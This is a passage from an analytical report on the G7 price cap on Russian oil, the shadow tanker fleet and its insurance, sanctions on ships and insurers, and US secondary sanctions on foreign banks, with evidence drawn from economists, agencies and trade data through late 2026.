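The refinery pays what it would have paid anyway. The shipping company collects $19 a barrel, spends $8 on the voyage and passes $11 back to the seller's side, or $7.7 million on the whole cargo. Every attestation in the chain gives a price of $59, which matches the invoice. An investigator with an itemized list of costs could notice that $19 is far above the going rate. But freight rates change from week to week, an old tanker on a risky route costs more than a new one, and the seller can spread the excess over commissions, port charges and insurance. The trader also writes the list that the club receives.

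It is uncertain how often this happened. Some economists used overcharging to explain why Russian oil appeared so cheap in early 2023. Kilian, Rapson and Schipper (2024), in *The Impact of the 2022 Oil Embargo and Price Cap*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper, reply that nobody has produced direct evidence of overcharging and that it does not explain why Urals fell well below $60. A seller faking invoices to satisfy the cap would have had no reason to go much below $59.

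That is a good argument about early 2023 but has little bearing on later periods, when the market price was above the cap and Western ships still carried the oil. RUSI calculates that tankers from G7 countries, many of them Greek-owned, moved nearly 30% of Russian crude exports in April 2026. With Urals near $70 and the European cap at $44.10, sellers would have needed to give a discount of about $26 a barrel to comply. Sellers do not give up that much when other tankers are available, so many of the attestations were probably false, whether or not the money above the cap was billed as freight.

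### What lowered the price of Russian oil

Russia earned less from its oil after December 2022. The US Treasury said in May 2023 that Russia was selling a steady volume of oil but making far less on each barrel, according to Axios' *U.S. takes a victory lap on Russian oil price cap* (2023). Babina, Hilgenstock and colleagues used detailed Russian customs records in *Assessing the Impact of International Sanctions on Russian Oil Exports* and found that exporters redirected crude from Europe to India, China and Turkey but earned substantially less from it. Neither finding shows how much of the loss came from the cap and how much from the embargo.

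Kilian and colleagues tried to separate the two. Between January 2022, before the invasion, and March 2023, the first month in which the sanctions were fully in force, the price Russia received for Urals fell by $32 a barrel relative to the world price. The extra cost of shipping the oil to India instead of Europe accounted for nearly half of this discount. To explain the remaining $17, they built a model of world oil supply and demand, calibrated to the data. Without Europe, India and China were the only buyers large enough to absorb the oil, and the model indicates that a modest increase in their bargaining power would produce a discount of that size.

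That leaves almost nothing for the cap to explain. Urals sold for less than $60 in the first half of 2023, so selling at the market price was legal and enforcement would have changed nothing. The cap did not hold the price down when the market later rose. Crude from the Baltic and Black Sea sold for more than $60 on average in the second half of the year, and crude from Russia's Pacific ports did so throughout 2023.

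The timing of Russia's revenue losses also weakens the case that the cap worked. Revenue from crude and refined products was 43% lower in February 2023 than in January 2022, close to the figure officials cited as proof of the cap's success. But much of the fall came before December 2022, as European buyers left voluntarily and world prices weakened. Revenue in December was only 15% below November's.

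Kilian and colleagues credit the cap with two effects. It made the EU relax its services ban, which might otherwise have caused a surge in oil prices and a global slowdown. It also led Russia to buy tankers with money it could have spent on the war, though they concede it is hard to say which tankers Russia bought because of the cap.

In *Understanding the Price Cap on Russian Oil* (2024), Catherine Wolfram, an MIT economist who helped design the cap as a Treasury official, disputed the analysis. She argued, among other things, that oil prices rose by about 20% in May 2022 because traders feared the coming services ban, and that the prospect of a cap then brought them down. If so, the cap lowered Russia's revenue before it was in place. Kilian, Rapson and Schipper, in *Response to "Understanding the Price Cap on Russian Oil"*, answer that growing demand or fear of the embargo would explain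 the rise equally well, and that prices began to fall in June, before public attention turned to a cap.

Wolfram also argued that Western firms charge extra for handling Russian oil because they cannot verify its price, so the cap costs Russia money even when the market price is below the cap. Kilian and colleagues think this contradicts itself, because there is no risk to charge for if the price is verifiable, and nobody can enforce the cap if it is not. But an insurer with a signed statement that is probably true still runs some risk of an investigation, and it can charge for that risk. Kilian and colleagues make a stronger case against Wolfram's evidence, because the $7 to $9 a barrel cited as the premium was the entire cost of freight and insurance.

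GAO reviewed the research, interviewed 11 outside experts and tracked Russia's exports and revenue. Revenue fell at the start of 2023, after the cap began, and again at the end of that year, after the coalition stepped up enforcement, but partly recovered each time. Energy Department officials told GAO that world oil prices, the import bans and the general risk of dealing in Russian oil had all mattered more than the cap. GAO found that the cap probably helped keep Russian production and exports stable. The agencies had set no revenue targets, so they could not say whether the cap had cut revenue enough.

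There is therefore better evidence that the cap kept oil flowing than that it lowered the price. The embargo, which did not require insurers to verify anything, had the largest measured effect on price.

### Sanctions on individual tankers

In October 2023 the United States also began to put individual ships on its sanctions list. The first were tankers that had used American services while carrying oil sold above $60 a barrel, according to Fortune (2024). In February 2024 the United States added 14 ships because they belonged to Sovcomflot, Russia's state shipping company, and Britain listed its first four in June. By July, 53 sanctioned tankers were idle. Avoiding listed ships is easier for other firms than following the cap, because a port, refinery or insurer needs only a ship's identity number and does not have to find out what the cargo cost.

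The biggest US action came on January 10, 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration sanctioned 183 ships. Within weeks, Brooks and Harris (2025) observed in *More sanctions on Russian oil tankers* that world oil prices had barely risen. Brookings' *The fading efficacy of US shadow fleet sanctions* used ship-tracking data to follow 134 of the 216 tankers on the US list. Those 134 tankers carried an average of 35 million barrels a month out of Russia in 2023 and 2024, but only 7 million a month in 2025, a fall of 80%.

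The Brookings analysts attribute the effect of listing ships to the threat of secondary sanctions, which makes Indian and Chinese firms wary of listed ships even though the price cap never applied to them. They also warn that the threat is fading. The United States has listed no more Russian shadow tankers since January 2025, and volumes on the listed ships picked up noticeably in July 2026. Weak enforcement may explain the increase, but so may a US license that allowed anyone to deal with those ships from March to June, when the closure of the Strait of Hormuz made every available barrel more valuable.

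The EU and Britain now list more ships than the US, with 671 and 627 respectively by August 2026. Researchers disagree about how much these listings achieve. Brooks and Harris (2025), in *An update on the efficacy of sanctions against Russia*, found US sanctions substantially more effective at reducing a ship's activity. The KSE Institute (2026), part of the Kyiv School of Economics, grouped ships by who had sanctioned them. It found that a US listing cuts a tanker's shipments by more than 70% almost at once, after which its crude shipments partly recover, while an EU listing works more slowly but eventually causes a larger fall.

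Timing may explain some of the disagreement. The EU had listed only 75 ships when President Biden left office, so a study from mid-2025 could capture few of the gradual effects that the Kyiv researchers describe.

A large fall in one ship's trade may not reduce Russia's exports, because another ship can take the cargo. Brooks and Harris (2026) report in *An update on Europe’s Russia sanctions* that shadow tankers and other non-Western ships rose from about 25% of tanker capacity leaving Russia's Baltic ports early in the war to 70% in 2025, despite the European listings. The studies of individual ships are good evidence that a listing disables a tanker, at least for a time, but much weaker evidence about Russia's total exports or revenue.

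### Can an insurer verify a price?

The International Group objected to the cap in a 2024 submission to a British parliamentary inquiry. The clubs and the shipowners they insure cannot check whether an attestation is true, and the itemized costs did not help because the clubs cannot check those either. Regulators were also asking the clubs for information they do not have about any ship that intended to trade with Russia. According to Lloyd's List's *Insurers tell UK government that oil price cap is ‘increasingly unenforceable’*, the clubs "do not have statutory or constabulary powers" and should not have to act as an arm of the state.

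The clubs also argued that the cap was driving away the ships it was meant to control. About 800 tankers had left the Group for the shadow fleet, and in April 2024 its clubs covered only 16% of Russian cargoes, according to Insurance Journal's *Key Insurer Says Russia Oil Price Cap Increasingly Unenforceable*. The paperwork was probably not the main reason, since shipowners had most to gain from leaving when the market price rose above the cap, and some came back later. In June 2025, after oil prices had weakened, G7-linked tankers carried more than 39% of Russia's crude exports, the highest share since the end of 2023, according to S&P Global.

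Defenders of the cap blame weak enforcement. Kilian and colleagues summarize economic models of the policy, which predict that a cap will cut Russian revenue and keep oil prices stable if tankers comply and no large shadow fleet exists. Neither condition held in 2024, and the Treasury accepted in January 2025 that its earlier enforcement had been insufficient. Harris and his Brookings colleague Robin Brooks want the United States to sanction the more than 500 tankers that only the EU and Britain have listed. Russia would then have to export less or return to Western ships that observe the cap. Isaac Levi, an analyst at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, told Liboreiro that the cap without serious enforcement was "like setting a speed limit with no cameras, police or fines".

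Sanctions on shadow tankers would answer only part of the insurance clubs' complaint. They could make Western insurance necessary again, but the clubs still couldn't tell a true price attestation from a false one. Somebody with the power to demand a trader's bank records would have to audit the sales. The clubs could help by reporting which ships they cover and who signed the attestations, which would be much easier than judging the price.

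A full ban on services would avoid the problem, since an insurer can refuse all Russian oil without knowing what any of it cost. Sweden's foreign minister, Maria Malmer Stenergard, has said a ban would be easier to enforce than the cap. The European Commission proposed one in February 2026, but the war with Iran then raised oil prices, and Greece and Malta, which have large shipping industries, threatened a veto unless the G7 joined. In April the EU adopted the ban in principle but put it on hold indefinitely. The Financial Times, cited by Liboreiro, estimates that Greek shipping companies have earned at least $3.8 billion from carrying Russian oil over three years.

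By December 2026 the allies were considering a ban on shipping fuel to Russia, which was short of it after Ukrainian drone attacks on its refineries. On December 4 some 40 countries met in Paris to discuss sanctions on firms that insure, flag or provide port services to ships taking fuel there (MarineLink's *Ukraine Allies Weigh Sanctions on Oil Shipments to Russia* (2026)). To comply, an insurer would need to know a ship's destination and cargo, but not the cargo's price.

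## How Russian oil moved to other ships and insurers

Russia could sell oil above the price cap by using ships with no Western connection, and it greatly expanded its use of them during 2022. These ships carried about two-thirds of Russia's seaborne oil exports in October 2026, according to KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026). Most are old, and outsiders often cannot tell who insures them.

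### How a tanker leaves Western oversight

Hilgenstock and colleagues at the KSE Institute count a ship as a shadow tanker only if it has none of five links to the countries that apply the cap: its registered owner, its commercial manager, the company responsible for its safety management, its flag and its P&I insurer. Any one of these links brings the ship under the cap, so an owner who wants to avoid the cap has to replace all five.

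Buyers assembled most of the fleet by purchasing second-hand tankers and then cutting their Western ties. The EU's 20th sanctions package now requires EU sellers to include a clause in every tanker sale contract forbidding resale to Russian entities or use in Russia, and to document the risk that this will happen anyway (West P&I). But the rule came after most of the fleet had changed hands, and a shell company that breaks the clause has few assets to lose.

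Shell companies also hide who controls a ship. *EU Targets Shadow Fleet Shipowners, Managers and Insurers in New Russia Sanctions* (Schuler, 2026) describes three companies, White Agate Marine, Citrine Marine and Serpentine Marine, that own tankers already under EU sanctions. Several of those tankers once belonged to state-owned Sovcomflot or its associates, and the EU says the ties remain. A Dubai firm, Lidoil, manages other tankers through shell companies, while an affiliate in Moscow helps raise the money in Russia.

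Flags change even more often than owners. Gabon's ship registry reportedly more than doubled in 2023, and about 98% of its tankers were high-risk ships with no identifiable owner (Wells 2025, *Who's insuring Russia's shadow fleet?*). Since December 2025, 41 tankers have carried Russian oil under the flag of Equatorial Guinea, including 20 that came from the registries of Cameroon or Sierra Leone. Twelve of the 41 have already left, mainly for Russia's own registry. Other ships claimed a flag that no country had given them.

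Ships can also transfer oil to one another at sea, which obscures where it came from. In September 2026, 33 Russian cargoes totaling 11.6 million barrels were transferred this way at least once, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia Shifts Oil Exports to Sanctioned Tankers in September* (2026), which summarizes data from the ship-tracking company Windward. The KSE Institute could not identify the destination of 47% of the shadow fleet's shipments in October.

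### How large the fleet is

*Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (Hilgenstock, Pavytska and colleagues, 2026) gives monthly counts of the ships that carried Russian crude or refined products from April 2022 to June 2026. A later edition extends the counts to October.

| Month | Shadow tankers | Oil they carried (million barrels a day) | Share of Russia's seaborne oil exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 68 | 0.6 | 10% |
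| December 2022 | 147 | 2.0 | 35% |
| September 2024 | 211 | 4.0 | 68% |
| June 2026 | 176 | 3.2 | 54% |
| October 2026 | 184 | 3.6 | 67% |

The number of shadow tankers had more than doubled by the month the price cap took effect, so Russia was not simply reacting to the cap. European buyers were already leaving, and the longer voyages to Asia needed more ships. The number peaked in September 2024, before the US sanctioned a large number of tankers in January 2025.

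Western ships have moved in and out of the trade since then. Tankers with Western owners, managers, flags or insurance carried 24.4% of Russia's crude in November 2025, when tighter sanctions were driving them away. S&P Global reported that the slower ships replacing them were causing a growing delivery bottleneck. By May 2026 the Western share was back to 33.2%, helped by the temporary US exemption (Lin, 2026, *G7 tankers support high Russian crude exports amid US sanctions exemption*). The shadow fleet is therefore a good but still incomplete substitute for Western shipping.

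Other estimates are much larger because they are not limited to a single month. Hilgenstock and colleagues found 502 shadow tankers that carried Russian oil at some point in 2024. Kaca and Pastucha, in *Russia's Shadow Fleet*, estimate that the fleet has at least 700 dedicated vessels.

The International Group estimated that 800 ships had left its clubs as a "direct result" of the cap (Zhdannikov and Browning (2024)). The claim is hard to verify, and the clubs made it while arguing against the cap. Some of the ships would probably have left anyway because of the EU embargo or to carry Iranian oil, and others may have been scrapped. The estimate is still good evidence that many owners thought they could do without the world's best liability insurance.

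### Who insures the ships

Most owners who left the clubs did not disclose their new insurer. Hilgenstock and colleagues could identify an insurer for only 85 of the 502 shadow tankers in 2024. None of the tankers that carried more than 5 million barrels of Russian crude that year had International Group cover, and the insurer was unknown for 92% of them. Among tankers that carried under 1 million barrels, 55% had Group cover. An owner who takes an occasional Russian cargo has good reason to keep mainstream insurance for the rest of its business, while a ship that only serves Russia does not need it.

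Russian firms are the main known insurers of these tankers. In early 2025, the firms that published lists of the ships they insured covered 220, including 90 at AlfaStrakhovanie, 49 at Absolute and 47 at Sogaz. Ingosstrakh, which plays the largest role according to press reports, and VSK do not publish lists.

The number of shadow tankers known to have Russian insurance has since risen. KSE Institute counted at least 33, insured by five Russian firms, in its March 2026 tracker, and 48 of 176 in June. Balance Insurance covered 20 of the 48, more than any other firm. The institute identified Russian insurance for 52 of 166 tankers in August, according to FleetLeaks' *EU Proposes Ban on Russia-Insured Oil Tankers* (2026), and for 78 of 184 in October. Some of the increase may come from better disclosure, but many tankers also moved to the Russian flag in those months, and their owners may have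 moved their insurance at the same time.

Russian insurers have no pool of clubs to share the cost of large claims. They reportedly pass their risk to the Russian National Reinsurance Corporation (RNRC), a subsidiary of the country's central bank. If a tanker they insured sank in the Baltic, the insurer would collect from RNRC, which would pay with state money.

A state can be a good guarantor, as Japan was for tankers carrying Iranian oil in 2012, but Japan was insuring its own imports and had strong reason to honor claims. Russia would be paying people in countries that it officially lists as "unfriendly". The EU and the United States have also sanctioned both RNRC and its parent, so a Danish or Estonian claimant might need a special license to accept the money.

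Some Ingosstrakh policies reportedly contain a sanctions exclusion clause, as Western clubs' policies do. Hilgenstock and colleagues warn that the insurer might use it to refuse a claim if the oil on board had sold above the price cap, even though the cap does not apply to a ship without Western links. Victims of a spill would then receive no payment from the insurer, even though the ship's insurance certificate was valid.

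### False insurance papers

Other tankers have carried insurance papers without real cover. In March 2024 a shadow tanker was in a collision, and Danish authorities later found that it had supplied false insurance documents, according to The Maritime Executive's *International Group*. The ship appears to have been the Andromeda Star. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that it had crashed in the Baltic, and that Bloomberg had found its European insurance to be invalid by requesting its documents under a freedom of information law. The EU then proposed barring the tanker from European ports and services.

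The papers came to light only because of a crash. The ship had been sailing through some of Europe's busiest waters, and a port official glancing at its certificate would probably have seen nothing wrong. Simon Lockwood, an executive at the insurance broker WTW, told Politico that a shadow tanker's proof of insurance is "not worth the paper it's written on".

Flag states are supposed to prevent this. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, advises them to ask an insurer for three years of audited accounts or similar proof of solvency, evidence of its reinsurance, and a credit rating. Another state that doubts an insurer can ask to consult the flag state. But a registry that competes for ships by asking few questions has little reason to make these checks. Hilgenstock and colleagues could confirm convention certificates for only eight of AlfaStrakhovanie's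 90 tankers, although the others may have had certificates that were missing from public records.

### Who would pay for a spill

The tankers without good insurance are also the most likely to need it, because they are older. In October 2026, 93% of shadow tankers were more than 15 years old. Hilgenstock and colleagues compared the 1,135 ships that carried Russian oil in 2024 and found that the 579 without International Group cover were 18.1 years old on average, compared with 14.4 for the rest. Of those 579, 24% were over 20 years old, compared with 8% of the rest.

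There is less evidence on accidents. Wells writes that groundings, collisions, fires and engine failures on shadow tankers are reportedly becoming more frequent, but gives no count. A larger, older fleet would be expected to have more accidents even if its ships were run as carefully as before. The ships are also military targets. Ukraine struck two off the Turkish coast in late November 2025, and ordinary liability policies usually exclude acts of war.

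If a shadow tanker ran aground near a Danish island, the liability convention would direct claims to the registered owner and protect the ship's manager and charterer. That rule works well when the owner has a good insurer. When the owner is a shell company whose only asset is the wrecked tanker, claimants have to turn to the insurer, and if the policy is false or the insurer refuses to pay, they have nobody else to sue who is likely to pay. Under a second treaty, oil importers in member countries finance an international fund, but its payouts are capped, and taxpayers in the coastal state would cover the rest.

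The price cap therefore shifted part of the burden of pressuring Russia onto coastal states. The International Group had warned of the same danger with Iranian oil in 2012.

Western insurers lost business mainly in Russian crude. The Group still covered 87% of the world's ocean-going tonnage in 2024, after the 800 tankers had left. Its clubs insured about 91% of the tankers that carried only non-Russian crude that year, and 29% of those that carried Russian crude. The Maritime Executive reports that some G7 insurers also turned down Russian cargoes that appeared to meet the cap, because nobody had told them how thoroughly to check a trader's statement. Gatekeeping theory predicts this kind of over-compliance.

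Tom Keatinge of RUSI told the British Parliament in April 2024 that some of the substitute insurers were within reach of Britain and the G7 and were breaching the price cap. He said governments should put them on sanctions lists.

### Checking insurance at sea

Most of Russia's Baltic oil passes through the Danish straits and the English Channel, so European states have a chance to check the ships. Nordic and Baltic countries and their partners announced insurance checks on vessels there, and Britain joined the plan. The governments presented the checks as a way to act against the fleet without breaking maritime law.

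Under that law, foreign ships have a right to pass through a country's coastal waters and through international straits. A coastal state can therefore ask a passing tanker who insures it, but generally cannot stop the ship merely because the answer is unsatisfactory. A port has much more power, since it can refuse entry. In late 2025 a sanctioned tanker with a cargo for Indian Oil Corporation had to wait at an Indian port while officials tried to verify its Russian insurance online, according to Wells.

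Hilgenstock and colleagues suggest using the checks as evidence for sanctions, with governments listing any ship that refuses to show its insurance or has inadequate cover. This is a sensible use of weak powers, but the checks have not visibly reduced traffic. Shadow tankers carried 23% more oil out of Russia's Baltic ports in October 2026 than a year earlier, and 96% of the ships were over 15 years old.

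Boarding has had a clearer effect. A ship that flies a false flag has no nationality, so navies may board it on the high seas. MarineLink reported that European countries have temporarily seized more than a dozen suspected shadow tankers since the start of 2026. According to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026), the number of shadow tankers under false flags fell from 120 to 48. By September, Russia had gone three months without loading a cargo on a falsely flagged tanker.

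But the ships kept sailing, and many moved to the Russian flag at a quickening pace. Around 100 did so between January 2025 and June 2026, most of them already under sanctions, according to The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched to the Russian* (2026). FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026) reports another 86 from July to early October. Russian-flagged ships carried 44% of the shadow fleet's oil in October.

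Sailing under the Russian flag makes the tankers easier to identify but harder to board, because they cannot be called stateless and Russian warships have begun to escort tankers through the straits and the Channel. Ukraine says the tankers changed flags to deter boardings. Russia is also contesting new IMO reporting rules that would require proof of insurance, according to Lloyd's List's *Russia challenges ship insurance rules as pressure on shadow fleet intensifies*. Russia calls the rules unlawful and politically motivated.

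### Sanctions on the insurers

The EU had spent two years listing ships before it turned seriously to the firms behind them. A listed ship may not use EU ports or services, but a tanker sailing from Russia to China can do without both. Hilgenstock, Pavytska and colleagues found that 431 of the 596 oil tankers the EU had listed by June 2026 loaded in Russia again after being listed. Between August 2024 and June 2026, those ships carried 1.03 billion barrels, or 26% of Russia's seaborne oil exports. In July 2026 the EU added 41 more vessels, including five that refuel shadow tankers, the first of that kind it had listed, according to The Maritime Executive's *EU Expands Shipping and Tanker Bans in 21st Russian Sanctions Package*.

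On November 16 the EU sanctioned 12 people and 101 companies and other bodies, including ship managers, shipowners and nearly 50 Russian banks and financial firms. It listed Balance Insurance for covering the Garuda, a tanker already under sanctions. The listing freezes any assets Balance has in the EU and forbids Europeans from providing it with funds.

The listing does little direct harm to a Moscow insurer with no European business. AlfaStrakhovanie was already under EU, US and British sanctions by early 2025 and still covered 15 active shadow tankers in June 2026. The listing could do more harm indirectly, if ports in India or flag registries elsewhere stop accepting Balance's certificates.

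A week later the European Commission proposed a broader ban covering all tankers insured in Russia, and the addition of more than 70 vessels to the sanctions list, according to Xinhua's *European Commission proposes 22nd round of sanctions against Russia* (2026). Under the ban, the EU would not have to build a case against each ship. All 27 member states must approve it. The Commission has not defined "insured in Russia", so it is unclear whether a policy from a firm in a third country with reinsurance from RNRC would count.

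S&P Global analyst Tanya Stepanova does not expect the ban to have a material impact at first. S&P Global found that none of the oil and chemical tankers that unloaded in the Netherlands in November had a Russian insurer. The Netherlands is only one country, but it has Europe's largest port, and tankers with Russian insurance have few reasons to visit EU ports now that the EU bans most Russian oil.

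The KSE Institute's figures suggest the same conclusion. Of the 78 shadow tankers with known Russian insurance in October, 70 were already sanctioned by at least one government. A ban would newly affect only the other eight, plus any ships whose Russian cover is still secret, which a port would have trouble identifying. An owner could also switch to an obscure insurer outside Russia.

Banning all Western services would have more effect on the ships that still use them, but it would also push their business into the shadow fleet. Lloyd's List noted that ships owned outside the EU and Britain could still carry the crude if they bought insurance with no connection to EU financial services.

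A meeting in Paris on December 4 discussed a plan targeting fuel shipments to Russia, which French officials call a "reverse maritime services ban". Western insurers might have more influence over this trade than over Russia's oil exports. Its tankers are more likely to have mainstream insurance, since their owners have not spent four years preparing to do without it. In November most of Russia's seaborne gasoline imports came from India, Morocco and Turkey. Diplomats said the plan could hit allies such as South Korea and Turkey and might need a phased start. The EU is discussing it as part of its 22nd sanctions package, and some member states oppose it.

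Ministers in Paris also planned to consider more boardings and a response to the reflagging. Russia's income from fossil fuels was €754 million a day in October, the highest since December 2022, according to Wickenden (2026) in *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*.

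## Banks under financial sanctions

An exporter of Russian oil can replace a Western-insured tanker but still has to collect the money, and most ways of collecting it involve a bank that needs access to dollars. The United States has used that dependence to make banks in other countries enforce its sanctions, and its threats to cut them off changed their behavior within weeks. Russia and Iran have since found other ways to pay, and the sanctions have also hurt customers who broke no rule.

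### Why foreign banks need accounts in the United States

A bank in Almaty and a bank in Istanbul usually hold no accounts with each other, so they pay each other through correspondent banks, which hold deposits and make payments for other banks. *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens to trade when these arrangements end. It notes that correspondents also provide letters of credit, which assure an exporter of payment once it has shipped the goods. Few banks do this work, because the relationships are expensive to set up and maintain. The five largest US banks hold 92% of all US trade finance claims.

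When a bank in Almaty sends dollars to a bank in Istanbul, the balances normally change on the books of banks in New York, so the payment must comply with American law even if neither customer has dealt with an American firm. GIS Reports' *Secondary sanctions may imperil U.S. financial leadership* calls these rules primary sanctions, which cover any transaction with a US link. Secondary sanctions need no such link, but they use the same accounts, because the US Treasury can order American banks to close or restrict a foreign bank's account.

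A foreign bank that loses its account at an American bank can no longer easily serve customers who trade in dollars. Koning (2024) argues that foreign banks comply quickly with sanctions because access to the American financial system is worth far more to them than their Russian business.

### Where a payment can stop

Suppose a dealer in Kazakhstan buys $200,000 of machine parts from a distributor in Turkey and pays in dollars. Four banks handle the payment, and any of them can stop it.

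| Bank | What it checks | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| The dealer's bank in Almaty | The dealer's identity, owners and reason for paying | Refuse the payment or drop the customer |
| That bank's correspondent in New York | Names, addresses and other text in the payment message, against sanctions lists | Hold the payment and ask for invoices or shipping papers, then release, return or freeze it |
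| The Turkish bank's correspondent in New York | The same message again | The same |
| The distributor's bank in Istanbul | The distributor and, if it is careful, the goods | Return the money |

A New York bank must freeze a payment and tell OFAC if a sanctioned person or company has an interest in it. If no sanctioned person or company has an interest in the payment but it would still break a ban, the bank sends it back.

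The software can only match what is in the message. If the Kazakh dealer is buying for a Russian arms factory that the message does not mention, the payment will probably go through. The New York bank depends on what someone further up the chain wrote down, as insurers do under the price cap. But because the bank sees many payments, it can notice when a new company with no obvious business starts moving millions.

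If the dealer and the distributor settle in yuan, the payment may not pass through an American bank. Secondary sanctions are meant to cover such payments.

### The BNP Paribas penalty

Between 2004 and 2012, BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, moved more than $8.9 billion through the United States for parties under sanctions and evaded the New York screening by leaving identifying details out of the payment instructions, as Adams and Zalan reported in *With $9 Billion Tab, BNP Paribas Pleads Guilty to Three Criminal Counts*. The clients' countries included Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

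In June 2014 BNP Paribas agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate the two main laws behind American sanctions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*. The $8.9 billion penalty was about as large as the sum the bank had moved in violation of sanctions. BNP had set aside $1.1 billion for the case. The previous record penalty was the $1.9 billion that HSBC paid in 2012 for money laundering. BNP paid more than 11,000 times the combined total paid by the three marine insurers that settled with OFAC between 2013 and 2017.

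American authorities also required the divisions at the center of the case to suspend dollar clearing for a year, according to Cadwalader's *Sanctions Update*. A bank can pay a fine out of profits, but it may lose clients who need dollars during a suspension.

Borchert and colleagues write that large fines appear to have prevented sanctions violations since the BNP case, though they do not test this. Fines for other kinds of financial crime kept rising. In 2020, Goldman Sachs received three that totaled $7.2 billion.

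### Iran's banks, and the banks that serve them

Iranian banks regained access to SWIFT, the payment-message network, in January 2016 under the nuclear agreement. When the United States left the agreement in 2018, the European Union remained a party, nobody had found Iran in breach, and European companies faced no European ban on trading with Iran. Those companies left Iran anyway because they could not risk losing access to the dollar, according to KSE (2025), a Kyiv School of Economics paper on sanctions applied outside a state's territory. In early 2019 the EU created a separate payment channel, INSTEX, for legitimate trade with Iran, but it did not succeed. A European firm that used it would still have needed its ordinary bank for all its other business.

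The United States then tightened its sanctions on Iran. *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage* (2021) lists further secondary sanctions on financial institutions in June 2019 and sanctions on 18 Iranian banks in October 2020.

In August 2026 the Treasury began Operation Economic Outcast, a campaign aimed largely at institutions outside Iran. Its first target among foreign banks was Banque Misr UAE. According to Xinhua's *U.S. imposes new economic sanctions on Iran* (2026), the Treasury proposed to end the bank's correspondent access in the United States, saying the bank had processed about $1.8 billion between January 2024 and June 2026 for 103 companies that may belong to Iranian shadow banking networks. That averages about $17 million per company, an amount that could easily pass for ordinary trade. The Treasury also sanctioned VTB, a large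 Russian bank, for helping Iran evade sanctions, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Sanctions Major Bank Helping Iran Evade Sanctions*, and acted against Iran's banking access through Türkiye. In November it sanctioned more than two dozen exchange houses, front companies and individuals, according to Xinhua's *U.S. imposes sanctions on shadow banking networks linked to Iran* (2026).

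None of these targets is a large Chinese bank. China's foreign ministry rejected possible American sanctions on its banks over Iran as unlawful and one-sided, according to Vedomosti's *Китайский МИД высказался против американских санкций в отношении банков* (2026). Cutting off one of the biggest Chinese banks would disrupt trade far beyond Iran, including American trade. The threat is therefore most credible against banks that are large enough to need dollars but whose loss would do the United States little harm.

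### The December 2023 order on Russia's military suppliers

By late 2023 Western governments had removed major Russian banks from SWIFT and banned many exports. Jiao estimates that, after the first round of SWIFT bans, exports to Russia fell by 24.0% from the EU and by 53.1% from the United States, on top of the effect of export controls. Chinese exports fell by only 4.59%. Makarin and Nigmatulina (2025) used Russian customs records to compare goods from countries that had banned their export with other goods. Russia's imports of these goods from those countries fell by 55%, but it bought replacements through third countries, so its total imports of sanctioned products fell by only 27% through 2023.

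Russian buyers could pay for many of the replacements in yuan or rubles without using the dollar system. On December 22, 2023, President Biden signed an order that exposed banks handling such payments to secondary sanctions. The order covered any "significant" transaction for sanctioned companies in Russia's technology, defense, construction, aerospace and manufacturing sectors (Steptoe reproduces the wording), as well as other support for Russia's military-industrial base. Debevoise's *Executive Order Creates New Secondary Sanctions Risks for Non-U.S. Financial Institutions* (2024) stresses that the order extends to conduct wholly outside the United States and to indirect support, such as helping a customer who deals with a military supplier.

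A bank could be liable even if it did not know what it was financing. Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024) describes the order as applying to banks that acted "knowingly or unknowingly". The EU's 2012 ban on insuring Iranian oil, by contrast, excused anyone with no reasonable cause to suspect a breach. Banks' separate duties under US export law do depend on knowledge.

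Koning points out that a Chinese bank could in principle still handle a payment for cars or dishwashers, but some banks did not try to separate permitted payments from prohibited ones. A businessman from Izhevsk who bought machine-tool equipment in China said his supplier's bank told him in December which goods Western sanctions prohibited. A few weeks later, the bank stopped all settlements with Russia, whatever the product or currency, according to Newsweek.

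### How much the order changed, and for how long

Banks had already reacted to the order by February 2024, although the United States had not yet used it to sanction a foreign bank. That month the US deputy Treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, said the order was "putting sand in the gears" of the network Russia used to buy goods (ThePrint, carrying a Reuters report).

Trade figures from that spring are consistent with his account. China's exports to Russia in March 2024 were 15.7% lower than a year earlier, and its exports of machinery fell for the first time since the end of 2022, according to Newsweek. The drop followed payment restrictions at several major Chinese banks. Turkey's exports to Russia fell by 28.3% in the first half of the year, to $4.16 billion, according to Turkish statistics in Charter 97's *Turkey Blocks Exports To Russia*. The Bank of Russia said in 2024 that pressure on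 countries friendly to Russia was also reducing Russian companies' export revenue, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russia* reported that oil payments were having problems.

These are year-on-year comparisons with no control group, so they cannot separate the effect of bank refusals from that of weaker demand or action by the Turkish government. The timing and the fall in machinery, which was among the goods most exposed to the order, suggest that bank refusals played a part. *The limited effectiveness of sanctions on Russia*, a Bank of Finland study, finds in simulations that secondary sanctions make re-exporting less attractive and impede Russia's access to advanced technology. The simulations support the direction of the effect but do not measure its actual size. *A game of cat and mouse*, from the Warsaw research institute OSW, reports that governments outside the sanctions coalition typically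 did little to stop evasion until the coalition pressed them.

The fall in total trade did not last. According to Chinese customs figures, exports to Russia were slightly higher over all of 2024 than in 2023, even though the Treasury had widened the threat in June to cover dealings with many more Russian companies and banks. Funke and Wende (2025) conclude that Russia kept significant access to restricted goods through countries that had not imposed sanctions.

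Payment difficulties lasted much longer. In June 2026 Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior executive at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, said payment routes were becoming "many times more complex". They needed extra intermediary banks, which often rejected payments without a detailed explanation (Ma, 2026, *Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits of de-dollarisation?*). *Αμερικανικό μπλόκο στο γιουάν* (bankingnews.gr, 2026) reports that by November the yuan's share of payments for Russian exports had fallen to 22% and the ruble dominated Russia's trade with Asia, and attributes the change to secondary sanctions. Nearly three years on, the threat seems to raise the cost of Russian trade more than it blocks it. Nobody has published a convincing estimate of the added cost for military goods, the order's real target.

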